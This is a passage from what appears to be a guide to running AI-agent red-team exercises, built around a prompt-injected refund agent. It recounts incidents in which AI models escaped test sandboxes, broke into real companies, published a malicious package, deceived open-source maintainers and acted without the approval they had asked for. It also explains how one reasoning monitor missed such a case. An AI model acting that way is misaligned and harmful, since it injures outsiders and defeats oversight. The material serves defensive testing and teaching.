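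If these reports are right, the defence would not cover reproducing the failure, the central step of an exercise like the refund lab. It would also treat nationality oddly, since section 9 of the present Act makes British citizenship immaterial to guilt. The government reportedly worries that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. In late November 2026, Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, still did not expect the bill until 2027.

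Other countries have gone further. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes a 2025 Portuguese law that accepts that some good-faith research happens without explicit permission. The researcher must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them at once, avoid harmful actions such as installing malware, and delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the repair. CyberUp, a British campaign for reform, wants a defence that weighs benefit against harm and considers the researcher's intent and precautions. That defence would protect more useful work than the reported British plan, but researchers would be less certain of their position because they would have to persuade a court that they had struck the right balance.

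Until Parliament changes the law, consent is the only dependable basis for such a test in the UK. The Record reported that a researcher who had entered a criminal's network raised his company's legal concerns with a senior police officer, who told him not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well have been right, but a business can't get insurance on the basis of that assurance.

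### Safe harbours for AI research

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to penalise people who test its systems within stated limits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks AI companies for two. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith, public-interest evaluation from lawsuits, provided researchers followed established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from termination. Both are necessary because researchers who are safe from lawsuits still can't test a model if they lose access to it. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers' accounts.

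The proposal's most important condition concerns who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved this decision to their "sole discretion". A company with that power could promise to protect all good-faith researchers, then deny protection to one who reported an embarrassing finding by deciding that the researcher had not acted in good faith.

Parts of the idea also appear in companies' policies. IBM's (2025) safe harbour policy defines good-faith research almost as the Justice Department does, but it adds IBM to those whom the researcher must avoid harming, leaves out correcting flaws, and imposes further requirements. OpenAI invites reports from hackers acting in good faith and pays for some of them through a bug bounty programme that is older than the proposal.

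The most direct successor to the 2024 proposal is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026), a standard statement that organisations can adopt to authorise AI testing. HackerOne, which announced it in January 2026, runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations and so has a commercial interest in more testing. CyberScoop reports that the statement builds on the Justice Department's policy and extends to AI safety and other research on unintended behaviour. This fills a gap because the department's definition covers only security flaws, which plainly include a false refund but may not include a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice.

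HackerOne's approach to disputes is also better than sole discretion, though rather vague. In *Safe Harbor*, its general framework for security research, HackerOne tells both sides to look to common best practice if they disagree about good faith. It excludes research done for extortion and asks researchers to clarify borderline conduct before they begin. But it isn't clear who would decide what best practice requires if the company and the researcher still disagreed.

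Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. A model provider's promise can't stop a shop from suing over an attack on its agent, and neither company can rule out prosecution. The refund lab needs signed permission, because a safe harbour is an open invitation for strangers to look for flaws and usually doesn't name the testers, the hours or the person who can stop the test.

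### Three cases

A student wants to attack a copy of a shop's production agent in a private sandbox, leaving the shop's own system alone. She doesn't need the shop's permission if she writes her own version from public code, with invented tickets and a mock payment key, because nothing in the sandbox belongs to the shop. She still needs to follow the rules of the model provider and the computer's owner.

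But if she copies the real instructions, tickets or key from the shop's systems, she needs consent for the copying itself, whatever she does later. The tickets still contain other people's data, and the key still works, so a successful attack in her private sandbox might send real money. Removing the key would prevent the payment but would not make the copying permissible. Her results would also apply only to her copy. NIST warns that test and production environments usually differ, and that testers can miss vulnerabilities as a result.

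*A client can't give permission to test a mailbox service it doesn't own.* Suppose a client signs rules of engagement for its agent, which reads email through an outside provider. The signature lets the contractor attack the agent, but it doesn't cover the provider's servers. NIST tells testers to verify that the public network addresses on a client's list are under the client's control, and it makes sense to check an agent's connections too. External testers may have to pay for damage they cause, so the contractor also has a financial reason to check.

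The contractor may still be able to run some tests without attacking the provider. Sending a message with planted text to the client's own test mailbox uses the service much as any correspondent would, though the provider's terms may forbid it. But the client can't consent to an attempt to read another customer's mailbox. The contractor should ask the provider for written consent or build a mock mailbox. A mock mailbox is often quicker, but it can't show how the real service would handle the message.

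A researcher might find the flaw by accident. For example, she asks a shop's agent about a late parcel and pastes in an email from the courier. The email contains a line telling customers to claim a refund, and the agent issues one. She has probably committed no offence under the UK Act, because she neither intended to reach the refund tool nor knew she was doing so.

If she pasted the email again to see whether the first result was a fluke, she would know what might happen and would intend it, so the elements missing from the first event could now be present. In the United States, the good-faith policy might well cover one careful repetition, especially if she returned the money. The reported British defence would not cover it, because she was not scanning and would have had to stop once she made the discovery. A published safe harbour might count as the shop's consent, depending on its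 terms.

If the shop has none, the safest course is to save the conversation, return the refund, report what happened and ask for permission to reproduce it. However, owners often want proof that a vulnerability is real before they act, and one strange refund is weak evidence. The shop can get that proof without putting her at risk by running her saved email through a test copy of its own agent.

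## Setting the scope and making it hold

Before a team runs a researcher's saved email through a test copy of its agent, someone has to decide what the copy may access. NIST's 2008 template includes lists of target systems and excluded systems. These lists suit a human tester, who reads them before picking each target. An agent picks its own actions from the tools it has, and one tool can reach many targets. An email tool, for instance, can reach anyone with an email address.

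### What the scope has to name

The exercise lead should list the agent's tools and limit the values the agent can pass to them. Permission to use the refund tool covers a £5,000 refund on a real order as well as a £5 refund on an invented one, unless the scope restricts amounts, order numbers and recipients. The agent's own software might not enforce these limits, since none of the three packages that Mellafe Zuvic examined did so by default.

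The scope should list the accounts each credential gives access to, because a key labelled "test" may work on a live system. It should also name every outside service the agent uses, including the model provider.

The scope should also define what the agent may remember between runs and what it may share with other agents, since agents can influence each other through anything they share. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents that were isolated in separate sandboxes but left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages.

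An agent can work for many hours with nobody watching, so the scope needs limits on the number and length of runs and on spending for model usage. It also needs a rule for how a run ends if the task becomes impossible. A human tester whose target goes offline will probably phone someone, but an agent may look for another target.

For the refund lab, the scope could be as short as this:

| Item | Terms | What enforces them |
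|---|---|---|
| Agent | One lab copy, with a named model version and fixed instructions | The lab compares both with the signed record before each session |
| Tools | Read a ticket; issue a refund | The agent has no other tools |
| Arguments | Refunds of up to £50 on 20 invented orders | The mock payment service rejects anything else |
| Credentials | One mock payment key | No real payment service accepts it |
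| Data | Invented tickets and customers | The lab holds no real ones |
| Memory | Nothing carries over between runs | The lab rebuilds the agent before each run |
| Outside services | The model provider only | A firewall blocks all other outgoing traffic |
| Runs and spending | 200 runs of up to ten minutes, and £100 of model usage | A counter outside the agent ends the session |
| Stopping | The exercise lead may stop at any time; a run ends if a mock service fails | A switch outside the agent cuts off its tools and its model |

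The exercise lead has to make sure these limits don't accidentally fix the agent's vulnerability. If the mock payment service also checked that a staff member had asked for each refund, the planted text would fail and the blue team would have nothing to reproduce. The £50 ceiling doesn't cause this problem, because a false refund of £20 still goes through.

### Written, told and enforced limits

The lab can write a limit into the rules of engagement, which bind the people who sign them. It can also state the limit in the model's prompt, or build the environment so that any attempt to cross the limit fails.

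A lab can set the scope of a test in rules of engagement agreed between people, state it in the model's prompt, and enforce it with technical controls that block out-of-scope actions. All three are worth doing, but only the technical controls work when the model doesn't follow its instructions. The rules of engagement don't reach the model unless someone puts them in its prompt, where they are just more text in its input. They make a forbidden action less likely but don't prevent it.

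An exercise lead has several ways to build the fence:

- *Blocked outbound traffic.* A firewall drops every connection that isn't on a short list of permitted ones.
- *Mock back ends.* An imitation of the payment service accepts the agent's calls and records them, but moves no money.
- *Fake credentials.* The mock key opens nothing outside the lab, even if the agent posts it on a public page.
- *Unroutable destinations.* Internet standards reserve certain names and addresses for testing, such as names ending in ".test". Nobody can register such a name, so it can't turn out to belong to a real company.
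- *A stop control.* The exercise lead can cut off the agent's tools without the agent's cooperation.

These safeguards overlap on purpose. If someone misconfigures the firewall, the agent might reach the shop's real payment service, but the mock key won't work there.

Enforced limits, such as a firewall, also leave the agent's prompt unchanged. Adding a warning about refunds to the prompt would change the agent under test, and the exploit might then fail for reasons that don't apply to the shop's real agent.

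### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's post *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, supplied the environments. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the connection.

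Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found six, about one in 23,500, in which a model broke into real organisations' systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model. All three models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, as is common when testers want to measure what a model can do.

In the first incident, Irregular's fictional target company shared its name with a real web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one on the internet and attacked it. The model extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It continued in all four runs even after writing in its reasoning that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

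In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

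An internal research model caused the third. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and ended the attack.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. It had reached two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

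Anthropic (2026) later added a fourth incident in a longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September. The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it by overlooking a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. The assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company with the matching name, which the July post left out.

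Six in 141,006 is not a reliable estimate of how likely a model is to leave a test when it has a way out. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully specified which periods, models and types of evaluation the runs covered. If many of the runs had no working connection, or had tasks so easy that the model had no reason to look elsewhere, the rate among the others would be higher.

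### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, focuses on the name clash. The company says it normally checks that a fictional name doesn't match a real company or website, but that in this case the check missed a little-known domain. It says such incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

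According to Irregular, the model's instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, and the model was never told to attack the real domain. This defence is weaker than it may appear, because Anthropic acknowledges that the prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. A model that couldn't reach the target therefore had no instruction against trying a company of the same name.

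A reserved name would have avoided the clash but perhaps made the test less realistic, since a ".test" address is a strong hint to a model that it is in a test. It would not have prevented the other two July incidents, which didn't depend on a name.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects the objections of security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, notes that Irregular gives three explanations for the clash:

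1. Its staff made an error.
2. The domain was obscure.
3. New domains can appear after a test has been designed.

Only one of these can be the cause, and Irregular's proposal to recheck names before each run directly addresses only the third. Woodward also objects that an outside reader can't verify anything in the post, which gives no dates and names no one responsible for the fixes. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thinks Irregular should have worked out how to monitor its tests before it sold them.

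Woodward is also right about the number of incidents. Irregular traces the disclosures to one evaluation scenario and calls them "not materially separate incidents". That may describe the cases OpenAI and Meta disclosed in early August, which both companies also attributed to Irregular's configuration. But Anthropic's three July incidents each took place in a different scenario. Irregular also wrote that it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google had not. Willison records that Google did not confirm until 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during another Irregular test.

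Irregular's position that manual review is insufficient but still necessary is reasonable. The Record's criticism that Irregular may be contradicting itself by promising more manual review is therefore less persuasive than some of the other criticism.

### Were these only configuration errors?

In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. The harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test. This conclusion has considerable merit. A working firewall would have prevented all of the incidents, and Anthropic had told the models to attack something while wrongly telling them that no real systems were within reach.

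Anthropic revised this conclusion about six weeks later, in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. It now attributes their conduct to the open connection and two faults. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The second is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

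Anthropic found evidence of bias by showing each tool result from the PyPI run, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate instance of the same model, Mythos 5. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, or in 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while working on the task.

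Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points after editing what the model had just seen. When restarted just before it committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, and in 88% when the signs of a real internet were stronger. It acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet deterred it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it searched for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

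Another of these experiments bears directly on limits that exist only in a prompt. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and counted how often Mythos 5 stopped:

| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder helped, but its effect faded within three turns, while the incidents lasted for hundreds. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

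The internal research model had looked like the good example in July, but it also did worse when Anthropic replayed the run. Each replay started when the model recognised a real company's name and lasted up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, so its original decision to stop may have been lucky.

That run also shows how much the design of a test can matter. The model worked on its proper target until the environment automatically shut that target down after 24 hours. The model then went looking for the target and ended up among strangers' machines. Anthropic later changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty, a change that takes almost no effort. In every replay with the new instructions, the model ended the task within four turns of finding the target down.

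These results warrant caution because the replays begin partway through transcripts in which the model was often already misbehaving, another model simulated some of the tool results, and AI graders classified most of the output. Anthropic was also investigating its own products. It has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

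### Agents with permission to use the internet

If an open connection were the whole explanation, one would expect models to behave well when testers had opened the connection deliberately and expected the models to use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set up its tests this way. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, one established and one new. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

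In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about 21% of the Mythos 5 runs. The figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort.

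In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance.

AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the intended scope, which may have pushed it outside. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads, because it hadn't thought those instructions necessary. But agents went out of scope even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The prompts in those runs didn't have that fault, and the connection was open by design, so a configuration error can't explain what the agents did.

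The differences between models support the same conclusion. Irregular's environments also gave Google's Gemini an unintended route to real companies, and Google says its model ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google didn't publish this account until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, but if it is accurate, models with similar opportunities behaved quite differently.

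A later AISI test simulated everything, so it posed no danger to outsiders. On 28 September, AISI (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security vendor Socket that draws on OpenAI's safety documentation, adds that in outside evaluations Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. Because no real network was open, these results show only how the models behaved.

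In a simulation, a model may act differently because it suspects that nothing is real. Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, but the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The opposite error is possible too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

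In the outside evaluations that Socket describes, Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. Software therefore has to enforce the approval step by blocking the action until a person approves it, because a model that is only instructed to ask first may ask and then act without waiting for an answer.

The configuration explains how models that were supposed to be isolated reached strangers' systems, but not what several of them did after they had good evidence of where they were. An exercise lead doesn't have to settle whether a model was mistaken, biased or reckless, because a firewall works in all three cases.

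None of these incidents was a confused-deputy attack, since no outsider planted text to direct the models. The agent in the refund lab has a modest task and no instruction to attack anything, so it is much less likely to look for targets. If the red or blue team uses a second AI agent to write tickets or search for variants of the exploit, the risk is greater because that agent is told to attack, so it needs its own limits.

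### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices:

1. Run the test in a sealed sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably catch and halt a run that leaves its scope.
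2. Check the configuration before every evaluation. Ideally, have the model itself try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.
3. Confirm that the challenge has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible.
4. State in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope.
5. Give the scope to a monitor that watches the run live, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model crosses a boundary.

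As part of the fourth practice, Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if a firewall fails, whereas a model that still believes it has no internet access has a reason to treat everything it reaches as part of the test.

Anthropic checked whether its new monitoring tools would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but one that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because the monitor relied on Mythos 5's reasoning and also classified the environment as simulated. A monitor for the refund lab should therefore check where the agent's calls go and give little weight to the agent's explanation of them.

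AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. After its incident report, it published an update on these security changes on 1 October and an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack on 23 October. OpenAI has also added monitoring. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said in early October that staff could now stop training immediately if a model used the internet in ways it shouldn't.

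On 9 October, Anthropic described further activity by its agents. The *New York Times*, as quoted by Willison, reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website.

The refund lab needs only a small part of this setup, but its exercise lead should still test the limits before the agent receives its first ticket. From inside the agent's environment, she tries to open an outside website and confirms that the connection fails. If the payment provider agrees, she then tries the mock key on its test service and confirms that the service refuses it. She also checks that a £51 refund is rejected. Last, she starts a harmless run and presses the stop switch halfway through to confirm that the agent stops.

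## What the red team hands to the defender

Once the limits hold, the red team gives the blue team a package containing the exploit and whatever the blue team needs to run it. The planted text is only a small part of the package. The same ticket might do nothing if the lab has since changed the model, or if the order already has a refund on record. If the package leaves out such details, the blue team can waste days wondering whether they made a mistake or the exploit never worked.

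### The exploit package

A package for the refund lab could look like this:

| Part | Contents for the refund lab |
|---|---|
| Claim | Text in a customer's ticket can make the support agent issue a refund that no staff member asked for |
| Versions | The named model version and its settings, the agent's instructions, and the code of its two tools |
| Starting state | 20 invented orders with no refunds, one open ticket, and an empty memory |
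| Attacker's position and rights | A customer who may file tickets, but may not order refunds, talk to the agent or see the payment key |
| Input | A staff member's request for a summary, and a ticket about a late parcel with a passage that asks for a £20 refund on order 7 |
| Expected evidence | A £20 refund on order 7 in the mock payment service's records, and a log in which the refund call follows the reading of the ticket |
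| Reset | Rebuild the agent, restore the orders and clear the payment records |
| Handling | Use the ticket only in the lab, store it as sensitive material and delete it on the agreed date |
| Contact | A red team member for questions about the exploit, and the exercise lead for anything that goes wrong |

The claim describes what happens but not why. If the red team wrote "confused deputy" at the top, the blue team could classify the weakness by copying the label.

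The blue team needs to know what the attacker was authorized to do to tell an attack from ordinary business. If a manager entitled to order refunds had submitted the ticket, the payment records would look the same, but the agent would not be a confused deputy. The red team can easily forget to include this information because it can run the exploit without it.

The evidence should come from the payment service because the agent's reply is unreliable. An agent can write that it has issued a refund without calling the tool, or issue one and leave it out of the summary.

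The handling rules matter more here than for an exploit that affects only one program, because the planted text is ordinary language and might work on any agent that reads it. If a member of the blue team asks her own AI assistant to summarise the package, and that assistant has access to company systems, it may act on the planted text in the ticket. The red team should keep the ticket in a separate, clearly labelled file and tell the blue team not to open it with any agent outside the lab.

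### How much to disclose

The exercise lead can give the blue team the whole package, only logs and symptoms, or just a report that something is wrong.

If the blue team gets the full exploit, they can start work within minutes. They can change the ticket one passage at a time to see which ones the exploit depends on, and spend most of the exercise on the cause and the repair. But they get no practice in finding an attack. They also know the exact wording of the planted text, so a lazy student can filter for that wording, see the exploit fail and call the agent repaired.

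For an exercise based on logs and symptoms, the exercise lead might supply the payment records, a list of the agent's tool calls, and a note from the accounts department saying that nobody had asked for the refund on order 7. The blue team then has to work backwards from the refund to the ticket, as they would after a real incident. They still don't have to spot the problem themselves, because the note tells them which refund to look at.

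The defender's task is easier if the logs include the result of every tool call, because they then contain the full ticket and a student can find the planted passage by reading it. If the logs show only which tools the agent called and with what arguments, the student has to form a theory and test it.

A bare report might mention only that this week's refunds look high. The blue team then has to decide whether anything is wrong, where to look, and which records to save before they are overwritten. This is probably closest to what a real shop would receive, and students can skip very little of the work. But they may run out of time before they reach the repair, or switch off the refund tool and never learn why it went wrong. The report may also be a false alarm, for example if a courier lost a van full of parcels and the refunds were all legitimate. An exercise lead who wants to train judgement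 should include some false alarms.

The refund lab uses the full package because it is meant to teach reproduction, classification and repair. A lab with more time could start with the bare report and release the rest in stages. If students had to write down their current explanation before each release, the grader could see who had worked out the cause without being told.

### Teaching labs

OWASP, a software security foundation, maintains WebGoat, a deliberately insecure web application for students to attack. A lesson explains a vulnerability and then sets practical assignments on it. Much like the exploit package, WebGoat has handling rules and a reset procedure. Students receive the whole application and run it on their own machines. OWASP tells them to disconnect from the internet while it is running, and by default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. WebGoat's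 *Release notes* also describe a way to set up an assignment for a particular user and reset it afterwards.

The software does the basic grading. According to OWASP's *Section 2*, part of an archived project on protecting WebGoat, when a student completes a lesson, a message appears, the lesson gets a green check mark, and the result is recorded on a report card.

WebGoat's documented objectives are to find and exploit flaws. Repair became a separate exercise, which OWASP's *Section 4* describes. The project's members wrote rules for ModSecurity, a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach a web application. The filter can stop an attack, but it leaves the flaws in WebGoat unfixed.

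A check mark also doesn't show how a student solved the assignment. The University of Northern Iowa asks for a screenshot of each completed assignment and a written explanation. It tells students who are stuck to try the built-in hints, a guide to the main exploits, or YouTube videos. A teacher can't easily withhold the exploit in a lab this popular, so the written explanation is the better test of whether the student understood it. Using a new case each year gives a teacher more control over what students know.

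SEED Labs, which Wenliang Du of Syracuse University started in 2002, leave more of the grading to the teacher. The project has received $1.3 million from the US National Science Foundation and reports that more than a thousand institutions use its labs. According to *Introduction to SEED Labs*, each lab is self-contained and runs in a container or a virtual machine, so every student starts from the same state. The University at Buffalo uses the labs in a security course but adds its own deliverables, grading policy and style guide for reports, so students who run the same attack at different universities could be graded on different things.

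In attack-and-defence contests, teams both exploit and repair flaws. Each team usually gets an identical server running flawed services, with no list of the flaws. Teams search their own server for flaws, patch the ones they find and exploit them to steal flags from teams that haven't patched yet. They gain points for flags they steal and lose points for flags stolen from them. The organisers also check that each service still works, because otherwise the safest strategy would be to switch the services off.

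### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The most elaborate recent contest of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Each team built a program that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, in which their programs ran for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the contest's design and results.

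According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the programs received the source code, a deadline, and tools for building, running and testing the software in each challenge, but not the number of flaws to expect. In a "full-scan" challenge, they had to search all of the code. In a "delta-scan" challenge, they also received a proposed change and had to find the flaws it introduced or exposed.

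DARPA's example of an exposed flaw is a settings change that activates old, vulnerable code. Hardy's compiler failed similarly when a new licence made old code dangerous. An agent lab could use this format by giving students the update that added the refund tool and asking what else the update changed.

Zhang and colleagues give the points for each kind of submission:

| Submission | Points | What the program had to supply |
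|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the software fail, for example by crashing |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the software working |
| Assessment | 0.5 to 1 | A judgement on whether an automated alert is correct |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | A grouping of the findings that concern the same flaw |

The organisers based these values on how much of a developer's time each submission would save. They deducted points for a wrong bundle because a developer would waste the most time untangling it. Programs that submitted immediately got full points, and those that waited until the last minute got half.

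Programs also lost points for inaccuracy. The loss was about 6% of a program's points on a challenge if half of its submissions were correct, and about 13% if 40% were. These figures fit a reduction of (1 − r)⁴, where r is the proportion of correct submissions. The penalty is so mild that guessing is often worthwhile, which makes sense in a contest meant to encourage exploration. A lab that trains people to repair payment agents should probably penalize inaccuracy more heavily.

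In the assessments, the organisers sent out 13 alerts, eight correct and five false. Each alert identified a place in the code and a type of weakness, which made it more informative than a bare report. The programs still had to determine whether it was correct.

The rules for patches changed during the competition. In the semifinal, a program needed its own proof of a vulnerability to get credit for a patch, which disadvantaged programs that were good at repair but weak at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested every patch against all the teams' proofs. The runner-up's account, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), notes that a team could use its proofs to get past a rival's patch, and that a proof and a patch together scored much higher than a patch alone.

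The exercise lead in the refund lab can catch a student who has only blocked one wording by keeping back several tickets that ask for the refund differently and running them against the repaired agent. DARPA also used functional tests, which the programs couldn't always run themselves, to check that a patched program still did its job. The refund lab needs a similar test in which a staff member actually orders a refund, because otherwise students could pass by removing the refund tool.

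DARPA's standard of proof doesn't carry over as well to the refund lab. A flaw counted only if an input could cause a crash through a test program the organisers supplied. The false refund doesn't crash anything, because all the software works as its developers intended. The lab therefore has to define proof by who was entitled to what, and the blue team needs to know the attacker's rights in order to apply that definition.

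The published results differ slightly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reported that the finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43. DARPA reports a detection rate of 86%, which would match 54 of the 63 flaws that Zhang and colleagues count.

### A benchmark for agents

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains test cases for tool-using agents that are very close to exploit packages. Each has a set of tools, a starting state made of invented data, a task from the user and a goal for the attacker. A placeholder marks where the planted text goes, such as the body of an email. Each case also lists the tool calls that would complete the user's task, so researchers can put the text where the agent will read it.

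Researchers can run the user's tasks without an attack and then pair each task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The first version has four environments, for office work, team chat, banking and travel, which gives

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (16 × 9) + (20 × 7) = 629

security cases from 97 user tasks. Ordinary software grades them by inspecting the state of the environment, for example to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the grader too.

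They report three measures:

- *Benign utility* is the proportion of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- *Utility under attack* is the proportion of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.
- *Targeted attack success rate* is the proportion of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

In the refund lab, the agent has to write a correct summary and issue no refund. An agent that refused to read tickets would have an attack success rate of zero, but its utility would also be zero.

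A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is incompetent. In 2024 tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Those models are long out of date, but any weak agent could cause the same confusion. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's remedy, which is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't issue a refund for a staff member, its failure to issue one for an attacker isn't evidence that it is safe.

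AgentDojo grades the defence, not the student who built it, so a student could try one defence after another until the score improved without ever explaining why the original agent failed. A course that uses AgentDojo would also need a written diagnosis.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and helpful third-party instructions. An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would be hard to hijack, but it would do badly on tasks that required following one. Shops have the same problem, since a ticket asking for a parcel to go to a new address may be genuine.

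### Ranges with no planted flaws

WebGoat's developers built its flaws on purpose, and the AIxCC organisers planted most of theirs. This gives the grader an answer key, which is how we know that the seven AIxCC finalists together found 54 planted flaws and missed the rest. But students then know there is something to find, and they are limited to flaws the designers thought of. AIxCC partly avoided this by including eight challenges with no planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the finalists found 18 previously unknown flaws over the whole final.

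AISI tests attackers on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In its earlier ranges, AISI arranged vulnerabilities into a chain, so a grader could count how many steps a model had completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), published a day later, gives the details. Zero Energy is the network of a fictional research company. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and had to recover a research department administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). AISI gave them no guidance beyond that objective.

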